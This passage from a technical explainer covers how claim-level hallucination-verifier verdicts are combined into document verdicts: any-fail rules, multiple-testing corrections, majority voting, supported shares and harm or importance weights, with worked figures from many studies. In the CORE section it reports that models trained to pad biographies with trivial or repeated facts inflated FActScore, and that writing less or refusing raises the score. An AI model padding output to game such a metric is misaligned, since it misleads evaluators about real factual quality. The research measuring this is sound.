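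Chance also affects localisation scores. A random guess is more likely to hit the error in an answer split into three sentences than in one split into twenty claims. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MedHal-Loc*, corrected for this by subtracting the hit rate of a random choice among each detector's own units. They inserted one error into each of 300 medical statements and checked whether the unit each detector ranked most suspicious overlapped the error. Checking clause by clause with an NLI model found the error 62.0% of the time, against 41.7% for a random clause. A more elaborate pipeline, which split statements into subject-relation-object triples, found it 39.3% of the time against 36.0% for a random triple, a difference that could be chance. This pipeline often extracted no triple that covered the error, so it could not have located the error in those cases. Yet it had the second-best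 F1 of five detectors on separate tests of whole responses.

### How accurate must the verifier be?

Solving the false-alarm formula for *f* gives the highest per-claim error rate that keeps document false alarms at a chosen level α:

f = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n).

For α = 0.10 and 20 claims, *f* can be at most about 0.53%. The verifier in the example has an *f* of 5%, so it would meet the target only for documents of one or two claims. With an *f* of 1%, it would meet the target for documents of up to ten claims.

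The same formula appears in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026), which studies solvers that try partial solutions and back up when a verifier rejects one. If the verifier rejects a viable step with probability α at each of *m* checks, the solver keeps the path with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. The tolerable error rate is therefore roughly proportional to 1/*m*.

Requiring two failures raises the limit on *f* for 20 claims to about 2.7%. Another option is to keep any-fail and lower the claim cutoff, so that the verifier fails only claims with very poor scores. This reduces both *f* and *s*, but it may be the better choice when documents contain a single error. Suppose the scores of true and false claims follow two normal curves of equal width, a common model in signal detection. Lowering the cutoff until *f* drops from 0.05 to 0.0053 reduces *s* from 0.80 to 0.47.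 Any-fail would then have a recall of 0.52 and a precision of 0.69. The two-failure rule at the old cutoff had almost the same recall, 0.55, but a lower precision, 0.47.

A real verifier may have no cutoff that brings *f* down to 0.5%. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a prompted Qwen-2.5-32B model on 6,921 claims from RAGTruth, where human annotators had marked the unsupported passages. At a cutoff of 0.5, the model failed 1,035 of 1,206 false claims (*s* = 0.86) and 1,549 of 5,715 true ones (*f* = 0.27). At 0.1, the lowest cutoff tested, *f* was still 0.19 and *s* had fallen to 0.79. Some of the apparent false alarms are probably correct, because Yu and colleagues relabelled the data and found that the original annotators had missed many errors.

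In that study, at least one claim failed in 98.1% of the hallucinated answers and 83.5% of the clean ones. An any-fail verdict would therefore have had a precision of 0.83, hardly better than the 0.81 from flagging all 916 answers. The sample was hard because another detector had already flagged every answer in it, including the 176 clean ones.

A much lower *f* is possible, but *s* can fall with it. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-4.1-mini check answers against European heart-disease guidelines. It refuted 606 claims and accepted 14,274. A manual audit confirmed 284 of the refuted claims as hallucinations, which puts *f* at roughly 2%. At that rate, a document of eight claims would still trigger a false alarm about 15% of the time if errors were independent. The system acts only on claims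 that the guideline contradicts and lets unverifiable ones through, which helps to keep *f* low. But the researchers estimate from a blind expert review that 452 accepted claims were wrong (interval 95 to 963). That would put *s* at about 0.39, with a range of 0.23 to 0.75.

Only about half of the failed claims in that study were real hallucinations, even with *f* near 2%, because precision depends on the base rate of hallucinations among claims, as it does among documents. A developer therefore cannot infer *f* from claim-level precision.

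A developer also cannot infer *f* from the cutoff alone, even when the scores are calibrated. *E-valuator* (2025), which presents a method for controlling false alarms when checking AI agents, makes this point with a toy example. Calibration fixes the share of claims at a given score that are true, whereas *f* is the share of true claims that score below the cutoff. Suppose the scores are calibrated, with 80 claims at 0.95 and 20 at 0.40. A cutoff of 0.5 fails 8 of the 84 true claims, so *f* is about 0.10. If only 20 claims score 0.95 and 80 score 0.40, the same cutoff fails 32 of 51 true claims, and *f* is 0.63. A developer therefore has to measure *f* on claims known to be true.

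### When errors share a cause

Without independence, *f* and *n* fix only a range for any-fail:

f ≤ document false-alarm rate ≤ nf (or 1, if nf is larger).

The lower end applies when the verifier fails either every claim in a faithful document or none. The upper end applies when no two errors fall in the same document. With *f* = 0.05 and 20 claims, the range is 0.05 to 1. A verifier that fails only the weakest claim in each 20-claim document would reach the upper end, because it would wrongly fail only 5% of the claims in faithful documents but flag every one of those documents.

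Recall changes much less. In the example with one false claim, it cannot fall below 0.80, because catching that claim is enough to flag the document. If the errors on true claims all coincided, and were independent of whether the verifier caught the false one, recall would be 0.81 and the false-alarm rate 0.05. Precision would then be 0.87, compared with 0.38 for the same *s* and *f* when all errors are independent.

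In practice, errors often share a cause. Retrieval may miss a page that half the claims depend on, or the source may use unfamiliar terms throughout. Suppose *f* is 0.41 in one faithful document out of ten and 0.01 in the rest, which averages 0.05. Any-fail then flags nearly all the difficult documents and 18% of the others, so the false-alarm rate is 0.26, compared with 0.64 if *f* were 0.05 in every document. Among documents of equal length, any variation in *f* around the same average lowers the rate, because 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ flattens as *f* rises.

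The clean answers studied by Mulakkayala and colleagues fit this pattern. They averaged about 2.25 failed claims each. If the errors were independent, with the same *f* and the same number of claims in every answer, at least 89% of them would have had a failed claim, but only 83.5% did. With 176 answers, the gap is only about two standard errors, and differences in answer length could also produce it.

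The two-failure rule can produce more false alarms when verifier errors share a cause. Suppose the 20 claims form ten pairs, each pair relies on one source passage, and the verifier wrongly fails both claims in a pair, with probability 0.05, or neither. Any-fail's false-alarm rate drops from 0.64 to 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, but the two-failure rule's rate rises from 0.26 to 0.40 because every error now comes with a second one. Duplicate claims have the same effect.

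Errors in repeated checks of the same claim also share causes. Masimov and colleagues ran their verifier with four ways of retrieving evidence, which together flagged 160 distinct claims, of which only 59 (37%) were hallucinations. Of the 55 claims flagged with all four methods, 31 (56%) were hallucinations, but requiring all four misses the other 28. If the wrong flags had been independent, very few claims would have been wrongly flagged with all four methods, but 24 were. Changing the evidence seems to have left many of the verifier's mistakes in place.

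Running the whole system three times and accepting a flag from any run raised the share of the 59 hallucinations found from 36–41% to 71–80%, close to what three independent attempts would find. However, each run generated a new answer, so some of the claims that a run "missed" may not have been in its answer.

### Multiple testing

Statisticians faced the same problem in experiments that test many hypotheses at once. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013) cites John Tukey's unpublished 1953 paper on it, "The Problem of Multiple Comparisons". In hallucination detection, each hypothesis is that the source supports a particular claim, and the detector rejects that hypothesis when it fails the claim.

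Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, define the familywise error rate as the probability of at least one false rejection. For a faithful document, this is the false-alarm rate of the any-fail rule. The oldest correction for it, Bonferroni, tests each of *n* hypotheses at level α/*n*, which is 0.005 for 20 claims and α = 0.10. It works however the errors depend on each other because it comes from the upper bound *nf* on this rate. The Šidák correction gives a slightly looser level of 0.0053 and is exact for independent tests. *Robustness of multiple testing procedures against dependence* (2009) gives the Šidák formula as the conventional per-test level.

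In multiple testing, rejecting a true hypothesis is an error even if another hypothesis in the family is false. Document-level recall, however, counts a hallucinated document as detected even when the only flagged claim is a correct one, as in the 12.5% of lucky detections above. A limit on document false alarms corresponds to what statisticians call weak control, which covers only the case where every hypothesis is true.

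Lehmann and Romano also bound the probability of at least *j* false rejections, again without assuming independence. The expected number of true claims that fail is at most *nf*, and every document that reaches *j* such failures uses up at least *j* of them. Therefore

P(at least j true claims fail) ≤ nf / j.

A constructed case reaches the bound, so no tighter bound exists without further assumptions. For the two-failure rule with 20 claims, the bound guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 10% if *f* is at most 1%, whereas under independence *f* can be as high as 2.7%. For the majority rule, which needs 11 failures, independence gives a false-alarm rate of about one in two billion at *f* = 0.05, while the bound allows 9%. The majority rule's apparent resistance to false alarms therefore depends largely on the independence assumption.

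The Holm procedure, which Lehmann and Romano describe as an improvement on Bonferroni, relaxes the significance level after each rejection. It would not change an any-fail verdict, because its first step uses the same α/*n* level as Bonferroni and the procedure stops if that step rejects nothing. It could identify more of the false claims in a flagged document.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, apply these methods to hallucination detection, but they combine several uncertainty scores for one prompt rather than scores for separate claims. They convert each score to a p-value, roughly the share of known-good examples that look at least as suspicious. They then sort the p-values and compare each with a limit that rises with its rank.

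With 20 claims, α = 0.10 and a small safety margin left out, their limits would flag a document if its lowest p-value were below 0.0014, if its two lowest were both below 0.0028, or if its ten lowest were all below 0.014. One terrible claim or several poor ones would therefore be enough. The method also needs a lot of data. A p-value below 0.0014 requires a reference set of more than 700 true claims, because the smallest p-value that *N* examples can produce is 1/(*N* + 1).

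### The preface paradox

Passing a document under any-fail means moving from trusting each claim to trusting all of them together, a step philosophers have long debated. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) imagines an author who believes every statement in a new book but also believes that at least one is false, because readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books. Each belief seems rational, yet they cannot all be true. Makinson tentatively answers that each belief can be rational even if the whole set is not, and accepts the perhaps unwelcome result that the author must then change some of those beliefs.

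The author's position is consistent when stated in probabilities, because small doubts compound, as they did for the twenty claims scored 0.97 earlier. They also compound in documents that pass the any-fail rule. In the worked example, a claim in a passed document has only a 0.4% chance of being false, but 8% of passed documents contain at least one false claim.

This effect is stronger in longer documents. If 1.8% of claims are false, independently of each other, 30% of 20-claim documents contain an error, compared with 97% of 200-claim documents. A verifier with *f* = 0.05 would flag almost all the 200-claim documents, so its precision on them would be 0.97, the same as if it flagged every one without checking it.

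## When does a majority or a supported share make sense?

Any-fail flags nearly every long document, even with a fairly good verifier, so developers often want a less strict rule. The well-known mathematical argument for majority voting applies to several opinions on one question, but in a document with twenty claims, each verdict is on a different question.

### Many votes on one claim

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose several voters answer the same yes-or-no question, each is right with a probability above one half, and their errors are independent. The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. If five verifiers check one claim and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

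10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94.

If each voter is right less than half the time, the theorem works in reverse, and a larger group does worse.

Majority voting helps when all the votes are about the same fact. Nineteen true claims in a document are not evidence about the twentieth. If a verifier passes nineteen claims and fails one, all twenty verdicts may be correct. The document then contains a false statement, and a majority rule discards the one verdict that identified it.

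*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. Their majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, even though at least two advisers vote against the rest in about 61% of cases. If eighteen advisers accept a claim and two reject it, the two are therefore almost certainly wrong, whereas if two of the twenty claims in a document fail, both failures may well be real errors.

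A majority over claims makes sense if the claims share one possible fault. Suppose a chatbot sometimes retrieves the wrong person's page and writes its whole answer from it. Each claim verdict is a vote on whether the answer matches the right page. With the verifier from the earlier example, which fails 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones, a majority over 20 claims would catch 99.7% of such answers and almost never flag a correct one. But errors usually appear among true statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts.

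### Databases voting on a citation

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, compared voting rules on whether a cited paper exists, a question with a single answer. Their benchmark mixes genuine references with invented or corrupted ones. They looked up 1,119 references in CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv, and counted a database as confirming a reference if it returned a record with a closely matching title. They then applied three voting rules to the same lookups.

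| Flag the reference if | False-alarm rate | Detection rate (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Any database misses it | 0.729 | 0.835 |
| Fewer than half confirm it (majority) | 0.201 | 0.417 |
| All three miss it (consensus) | 0.049 | 0.251 |

Flagging a reference when any database misses it works poorly because each database covers only part of the literature. The three false-alarm rates add up to 0.98, which is the average number of databases, out of three, that missed a genuine reference. A database therefore failed to find a genuine paper about a third of the time. A majority or consensus rule avoids many false alarms because another database often has the paper.

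The same sum for the false references is 1.50, so a database missed them only half the time. Condorcet's theorem gives a majority no advantage over a single vote when each vote is right only half the time. Many of the false references are real papers with the wrong venue or a slightly altered title, so a title search still finds them. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend combining agreement among databases that a reference is missing with a check for contradictory details. Their tool does this and reached a detection rate of 0.820 with a false-alarm rate of 0.051, though they treat that result as an upper bound because they developed the tool alongside the benchmark.

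Kim and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the exact rates in the table, because the title match is a proxy for the judgement a language model makes when it reads the search results. They expect the ordering of the rules to carry over, but not the level of each rate. GPT-5.1 with access to such databases, for example, had a false-alarm rate of 0.478 and a detection rate of 0.967. At a base rate of 2%, which they consider realistic for conference submissions, the rates in the table give even the consensus rule a precision of only about 9%, compared with 4% for the majority rule and 2% for the any-miss rule.

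### Vote on each claim, then apply any-fail

A common two-stage detector design has several verifiers vote on each claim, then flags the document if a majority rejects any claim. It uses majority voting across verifiers, where the theorem applies, and any-fail across claims, where one error is enough.

Take three verifiers, each with the error rates from the earlier example (*s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05), and assume that their errors are independent. A majority of the three fails a false claim with probability 0.896 and a true one with probability 0.007. For documents of 20 claims, with one false claim in each hallucinated document and a base rate of 30%, the results are:

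| Set-up | False-alarm rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier, any-fail | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Three verifiers vote on each claim, then any-fail | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Each verifier applies any-fail, then the three vote on the document | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.37 |

The order of the steps matters a lot. In the last row, each verifier wrongly flags 64% of faithful documents. Because that is more than half, a vote among three such verifiers increases false alarms.

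The two orders can give different verdicts even on a document with only three claims. Suppose each of three verifiers fails a different claim. Every claim then passes by two votes to one, so the document passes if the verifiers vote on each claim. But every verifier has failed one claim, so the document fails unanimously if they vote on the document as a whole. Social choice theorists call this conflict the doctrinal paradox.

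*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a fact-checking engine with a similar structure. It splits a claim into parts, checks each part with language models from different companies, and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. The claim holds only if its parts hold. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the engine wrongly rejected a smaller share of supported claims than its strictest model did alone (by 2.7 percentage points), but it also caught a smaller share of unsupported ones (by 2.0 points). Its balanced accuracy was 80.00%, against 79.63% for that model, a difference that could be chance.

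The remaining errors would still be a problem for long documents. The two more lenient models rejected about 11% of supported claims, and the engine was stricter than either. If errors were independent, any-fail at *f* = 0.11 would flag 90% of faithful 20-claim documents. This estimate is rough because some of the benchmark's "claims" are whole summaries.

Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, average scores instead of counting votes. Two language models rate how strongly the evidence contradicts each claim, and the system averages their ratings. It then takes the highest average in the summary, so that accurate sentences cannot dilute one severe error. If one model is certain of a contradiction and the other finds none, the claim gets 0.5, and the result depends on the cutoff.

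The gain from any of these designs depends on whether the verifiers make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this on natural language inference, the task that many verifiers perform. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled 1,000 sentence pairs. Their answers were compared with the most common label among 100 human annotators. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been about 94% accurate. The actual majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and the best single model was 71.8% accurate. On a second dataset, the best model beat the majority vote by 84.2% to 77.7%.

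Kohli converts the correlation between the models' errors into an effective number of independent votes. For *k* judges with an average pairwise error correlation of φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With a correlation of φ = 0.391, the panel of *k* = 9 judges is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because when all nine models gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges.

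The direction of the shared errors also matters for any-fail. In 51% of the cases where all nine models were wrong, they wrongly predicted a contradiction. A detector would turn such an error into a failed claim, and no vote among the models would remove it. For example, if three verifiers all wrongly fail the same 3% of true claims, a majority vote among them cannot bring *f* below 3%. Any-fail would then flag at least 46% of faithful 20-claim documents, assuming these errors fall independently across claims.

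### What supported shares were built for

FActScore popularised the supported share as a measure of factual quality. Min and colleagues asked language models for biographies of 183 people, split each biography into atomic facts (short statements with one piece of information each), and checked these against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the fraction of its facts that Wikipedia supports. A model's score is the average over its biographies, excluding prompts it declined to answer.

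FActScore uses the share of supported facts because an all-or-nothing label hides differences in quality. In the paper's example, one biography has 66.7% of its facts supported and another has 10.0%, but a strict label would give both a zero. An any-fail rule would also hide most of the difference between models. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%, but their biographies averaged 26 to 41 facts each, so any-fail would have flagged nearly all of them.

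FActScore gives every fact equal weight by definition, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as an invented criminal conviction. The score also doesn't penalize a biography for what it leaves out, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by writing less or refusing more often. ChatGPT declined about 14% of the prompts.

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced the supported share that the Ragas library calls faithfulness. They wanted to let developers of retrieval-based question-answering systems test changes quickly, without paying for human labels each time. Newer benchmarks still use shares to rate models. *HalluHard* (2026), which tests models in multi-turn conversations, defines its hallucination rate as the share of verifiable claims that are hallucinated.

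### How true claims hide a false one

None of these scores was designed to decide whether a particular document is safe to publish, and dilution makes them poor at it. One false claim leaves a supported share of 0.75 in a document of four claims and 0.95 in a document of twenty. In general, a document with *k* false claims reaches a share of at least *c* once its total number of claims is

n ≥ k / (1 − c).

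At a cutoff of 0.8, a document with one false claim passes if it has at least four true ones, and a document with three false claims passes if it has at least twelve true ones.

Extra claims can raise the supported share even when they tell the reader nothing. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating ten times that Biden is human. They trained models to write this kind of filler and scored the results with FActScore. Mistral's biographies scored 54.0% normally, 83.0% after training to state the obvious and 78.0% after training to repeat easy facts. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% when it stated the obvious.

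Filler can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took clean biographies and altered each supported claim, with probability one half, to make it false. They then added sentences from the models trained to write filler. With enough filler, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean originals.

CORE, their remedy, removes repeated claims and claims that would be true of almost anyone before it computes the supported share. With CORE, the share for Mistral's statements of the obvious fell from 83.0% to 36.2%, while the share for its normal biographies fell only from 54.0% to 49.6%. This makes padding with such claims much less effective, which is especially useful when developers train a model to score well on the metric. Informative true claims can still dilute a false one, so a biography with nineteen distinct, interesting facts and one invented criminal conviction still scores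 0.95.

Even without padding, a high share of supported claims can occur alongside many faulty documents. *DealsFlow* (2026) describes an AI system that writes reports on start-ups for venture capital investors. Two reviewers checked all 240 cited claims in 20 reports and found 84.2% fully supported and 93.3% at least partly supported, yet 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. The reviewers did not rate how serious the faults were, and some of the 29 corrections repaired citations or added missing material, so the 14 is not a pure any-fail count. But an investor who saw only the 84.2% could easily have expected most of the reports to be usable without correction.

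### Comparing systems and tolerating slips

A share works better for comparing systems, partly because verifier errors affect it less severely. If a fraction *q* of a system's claims are false, the share that the verifier passes is, on average,

(1 − f) − q(s − f).

Suppose a verifier fails 80% of false claims (*s* = 0.8) and 5% of true ones (*f* = 0.05). A system with 5% false claims then gets an expected supported share of 0.9125, and a system with 10% gets 0.875. Both figures are below the true shares of 0.95 and 0.90, and the gap between them is smaller, but the better system still scores higher. This holds for any verifier that fails false claims more often than true ones, as long as its error rates are the same for both systems. If it makes more errors on one system's writing style, the order could reverse.

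Es and colleagues tested Ragas on comparisons of this kind. Human annotators judged which of two answers was more faithful to a Wikipedia page, and the Ragas score matched their choice 95% of the time. A 0-to-10 score from ChatGPT matched it only 72% of the time. The comparison was fairly easy, since ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair without seeing the page. The results also don't support any particular cutoff, because a score can rank two answers correctly without showing whether either is good enough.

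For single documents, a supported share makes sense when isolated errors do little harm. Meshkov gives the example of a casual chatbot, whose users may value lively improvisation more than complete accuracy. Meshkov thinks an expert would rate the harmless technical-support answer described earlier at 0.8 to 0.9 (its share was 0.67) and the dangerous medical answer at 0.3 to 0.5 (its share was 0.75). These ratings are Meshkov's own estimates, but they fit each answer's purpose better than the shares do.

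Readers may also tolerate only a certain number of errors, and a cutoff on the supported share doesn't limit that number. A cutoff of 0.9 allows one false claim in an answer with ten claims and ten in a report with a hundred. That is reasonable if readers look up one fact at a time, since the risk per lookup is the same in both documents. But someone who relies on the whole report is exposed to all ten errors.

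## Do weights help?

When a document is scored by its share of supported claims, weights can make a wrong drug dose count more than a wrong approval date, but developers use weights for different reasons that often conflict. A claim may deserve more weight because it is central to the user's question, an error in it would do more harm, the verifier is more confident in its verdict, or its score is among the lowest in the document.

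Suppose a dog owner asks what a certain painkiller treats, and the answer makes five claims. The ratings here are made up.

| Claim | Importance to the question | Harm if wrong (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| What the drug treats | 5 | 4 |
| Drug class | 1 | 2 |
| Year of approval | 1 | 1 |
| Given by mouth | 1 | 2 |
| Daily dose | 1 | 5 |

Let vᵢ be 1 if the source supports claim *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢ be the claim's weight. The weighted supported share is

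(w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

The next table shows this share when exactly one claim is wrong. The harm weights are the ratings raised to the power 2.426, an exponent explained below.

| Wrong claim | Equal weights | Importance weights | Harm weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of approval | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Daily dose | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| What the drug treats | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

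At a cutoff of 0.85, equal weights flag all three answers. Importance weights pass the answer with the wrong year. That error is minor, but if the gold label counts any unsupported claim as a hallucination, the weights turn a correct flag into a miss. They also pass the answer with the wrong dose, because the owner didn't ask about the dose. Harm weights flag that answer but pass the one with the wrong year.

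True claims can still dilute a false one when shares are weighted. If a false claim has weight *w* and the true claims have a total weight of *W*, the share is W/(W + w), and the document passes at a cutoff *c* once W ≥ cw/(1 − c). At *c* = 0.8, a document with a false claim of weight 5 passes if it also has twenty true claims of weight 1. To avoid this, a rule has to use the weights for something other than averaging, such as choosing which claims must pass.

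### Importance

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) uses claim importance both to score answers and to flag them. GPT-4o labels each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the query, regardless of whether the claim is correct. One metric is the share of vital claims that are supported. Another flags the answer if any vital claim is unsupported, which is an any-fail rule restricted to vital claims.

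They tested the metrics on answers to 6,733 queries. Some queries had a single answer, while others were open-ended, such as requests for a biography. For each answer, GPT-4o also wrote a version that falsified the most important piece of information, for example by changing Geronimo's tribe from Apache to Sioux.

| Measure | Single-answer: normal | Single-answer: falsified | Open-ended: normal | Open-ended: falsified |
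|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported share, all claims | 82.6% | 76.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Supported share, vital claims | 72.8% | 48.7% | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 89.5% | 52.7% | 73.8% |

The plain share barely changes because one altered fact affects few of the 22 to 29 claims in an average answer. The restricted any-fail rule flags 89.5% of the falsified single-answer responses, but it also flags 45.0% of the normal ones. Some of those flags are probably correct because the normal answers also contain errors, so these figures don't measure the rule's precision. We can still roughly estimate the rule's sensitivity to the edit by assuming that falsifying a fact never removed a flag. On that assumption, the edit triggered a new flag in 81% of the single-answer responses that would otherwise have passed, but in only 45% of the open-ended ones.

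Importance is harder to define for open-ended queries. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more in a biography than their birthplace. GPT-4o labelled an average of 11.3 claims as vital in the normal open-ended answers, compared with 4.3 in the single-answer ones. With so many vital claims, the restricted rule behaves more like ordinary any-fail.

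An answer that avoids the question by leaving out the key fact can also pass, because it may contain no vital claims to fail. Wanner and colleagues therefore measure omissions separately, against a list of facts that a good answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also weights reference facts by relevance and salience when measuring how many an answer covers.

Numerical importance weights need some justification. Wanner and colleagues tried weights that fall steadily from the most to the least important claim, but these separated normal from falsified answers less clearly than the any-fail version did. Wanner and colleagues also leave open where the values should come from. *MAD-Fact* (2025) bases a fact's weight on how many reference answers, written by several models, mention it. An invented claim will usually appear in none of those answers, so this method gives little guidance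 on how to weight it.

Weights can also make a detector worse. QuestEval checks summaries by generating questions and comparing the answers found in the source with those found in the summary. Laban and colleagues left out its optional component for weighting the questions because it lowered QuestEval's overall performance on their validation data.

### Harm

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, weight claims in veterinary answers by how much harm could follow if a claim were wrong and a vet acted on it. A language model rates each claim from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm). The unverified harm in a passage is

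Σ wᵢᵖ(1 − vᵢ), with p = 2.426.

The exponent makes a claim rated 5 count about 50 times as much as one rated 1. Kartáč and colleagues chose it so that, if all five ratings were equally common, claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight.

Supported claims don't dilute the sum of the unsupported claims' weights, because they add nothing to it. Dividing that sum by the total weight of all claims gives a number between 0 and 1, but it brings dilution back. If a document has one unsupported dose claim rated 5 and ten supported claims each rated 4, the harm-weighted share of supported claims is still 0.89.

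Veterinary students and practitioners rated 4,068 claims from answers by six language models. The researchers computed rank correlations between automatic and human scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the weighted shares for each passage had a correlation of 0.776 with their human counterparts. Without the harm ratings, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.787. For the undivided sum, including the harm ratings raised the correlation from 0.683 to 0.750.

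These correlations can't show that the formula matches the experts' overall judgement of a passage, because nobody asked them for one. The human scores come from putting the experts' ratings of individual claims through the same formula. The experts also agreed less about harm than about support. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.467 for harm and 0.623 for support. Kartáč and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to systematic differences in how raters used the scale, and corrected for these when combining the ratings.

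Harm ratings can also determine which claims count toward the verdict. Kartáč and colleagues flag a passage as high-risk if it has at least one unsupported claim rated 4 or 5 for harm. With the strongest judges, this rule found at least 80% of the passages rated high-risk by humans, with somewhat lower precision. Flagging without regard to harm had considerably lower precision, as expected when the goal is to find only dangerous errors.

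Other scoring systems differ widely in how much more weight they give severe errors than minor ones. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark for medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24, a ratio chosen because it kept model rankings stable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives a numerical dose such as "take 50 mg" a weight of 3.0 and a frequency such as "twice daily" 1.5, and warns that its weights are not calibrated estimates of clinical risk. Stable rankings and transparent weights help compare models, but neither shows how many mild errors are as bad as one severe error.

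A scoring system can also cap the result. *PsyInterviewee* (2026), which evaluates simulated patients in mental health interviews, starts one of its scores at 5 and subtracts 0.8 for each turn whose worst error is minor, 1.8 if it is material and 3.0 if it is severe. It also subtracts 0.2 for each faulty turn after the first. Turns without errors add nothing, so a single severe error limits the score to at most 2.

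### Confidence and rank

A simple confidence weight is

wᵢ = |2sᵢ − 1|,

which is 0 for a support score of 0.5 and 1 for a score of 0 or 1. Suppose four claims in the painkiller answer score 0.95 and the dose scores 0.10. The weighted supported share is 3.6/4.4, or 0.82. If the dose scores 0.45 instead, the share rises to 3.6/3.7, or 0.97, although the plain share is 0.80 in both cases.

Confidence weights remove many borderline false alarms, but they also hide errors that the verifier flags with low confidence. They don't help with the verifier's confident mistakes, which keep nearly full weight. Such mistakes can be common, as in Kohli's test, where all nine models sometimes gave the same wrong label.

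Rank weights depend only on the order of the scores. If s₍₁₎ is the lowest score, s₍₂₎ the next lowest and so on, a rank-weighted average is

a₁s₍₁₎ + a₂s₍₂₎ + … + aₙs₍ₙ₎,

where the weights add up to 1. Putting all the weight on the lowest score gives the minimum, and equal weights give the arithmetic mean. An average of the two lowest scores is a compromise. It gives the painkiller answer 0.525 if the dose scores 0.10, and 0.70 if it scores 0.45.

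Adding well-supported claims doesn't change the average of the lowest scores much, as long as the number of scores averaged stays fixed. If the rule averages the lowest tenth instead, the result depends on the document's length. With one claim at 0.10 and the rest at 0.95, the average is 0.10 for a document of ten claims and 0.865 for a document of a hundred.

### One setting for strictness

In Meshkov's temperature-controlled verdict aggregation, a language model gives each claim one of five verdicts, worth 1.0 (fully supported), 0.9 (mostly), 0.7 (partially), 0.3 (minimally) and 0 (not at all). A temperature *T* between 0.1 and 1 then sets the exponent of the power mean and a penalty:

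p = −8 + 22.5(T − 0.1)

score = Mₚ × (1 − u)^(1.5 − T).

Here *u* is the share of claims with no support. Low temperatures make the rule strict, and *T* = 0.5 gives the arithmetic mean before the penalty.

At *T* = 0.3, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a document with nine fully supported claims and one wholly unsupported claim. The exponent is −3.5, which turns the 10⁻⁹ that stands in for the zero into about 10³¹·⁵, while the other nine claims add only 9 to the sum. The formula then averages these terms and undoes the power.

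| Temperature | Exponent p | Score with one wholly unsupported claim in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −5.75 | about 0.000000001 |
| 0.3 | −3.5 | about 0.000000002 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 5.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.93 |

At any ordinary cutoff, the strict settings therefore act as an any-fail rule for claims with no support. Partial failures lower the score less. If the tenth claim has minimal support instead of none, the score at *T* = 0.3 is 0.56.

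Meshkov tested the method on three datasets of 172 to 198 items, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For faithfulness in SummEval's news summaries, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.642 at *T* = 0.2 and 0.3, and 0.667 at *T* = 0.9. The plain supported share from Ragas had a correlation of 0.676. Its difference from 0.667 could easily be chance (*p* = 0.76), even though Meshkov picked the best of five temperatures on the same data.

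Near-zero scores reduce the correlation so little because rank correlation depends only on the order of the documents. At strict settings, the score of a document with any wholly unsupported claim depends almost entirely on the share of such claims, and it falls as that share rises. These documents therefore stay in much the same order as if they were ranked by their share of supported claims. This probably also explains why *T* = 0.2 and *T* = 0.3 gave identical correlations on all three datasets. Strict settings would have a much larger effect on yes-or-no verdicts at a cutoff of 0.5.

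Most of the benefit on SummEval came from the penalty. Removing it lowered the best correlation from 0.667 to 0.610, while replacing the power mean with an arithmetic mean lowered it only to 0.663. The penalty depends on the share of claims with no support, so it is similar to measuring the share of supported claims.

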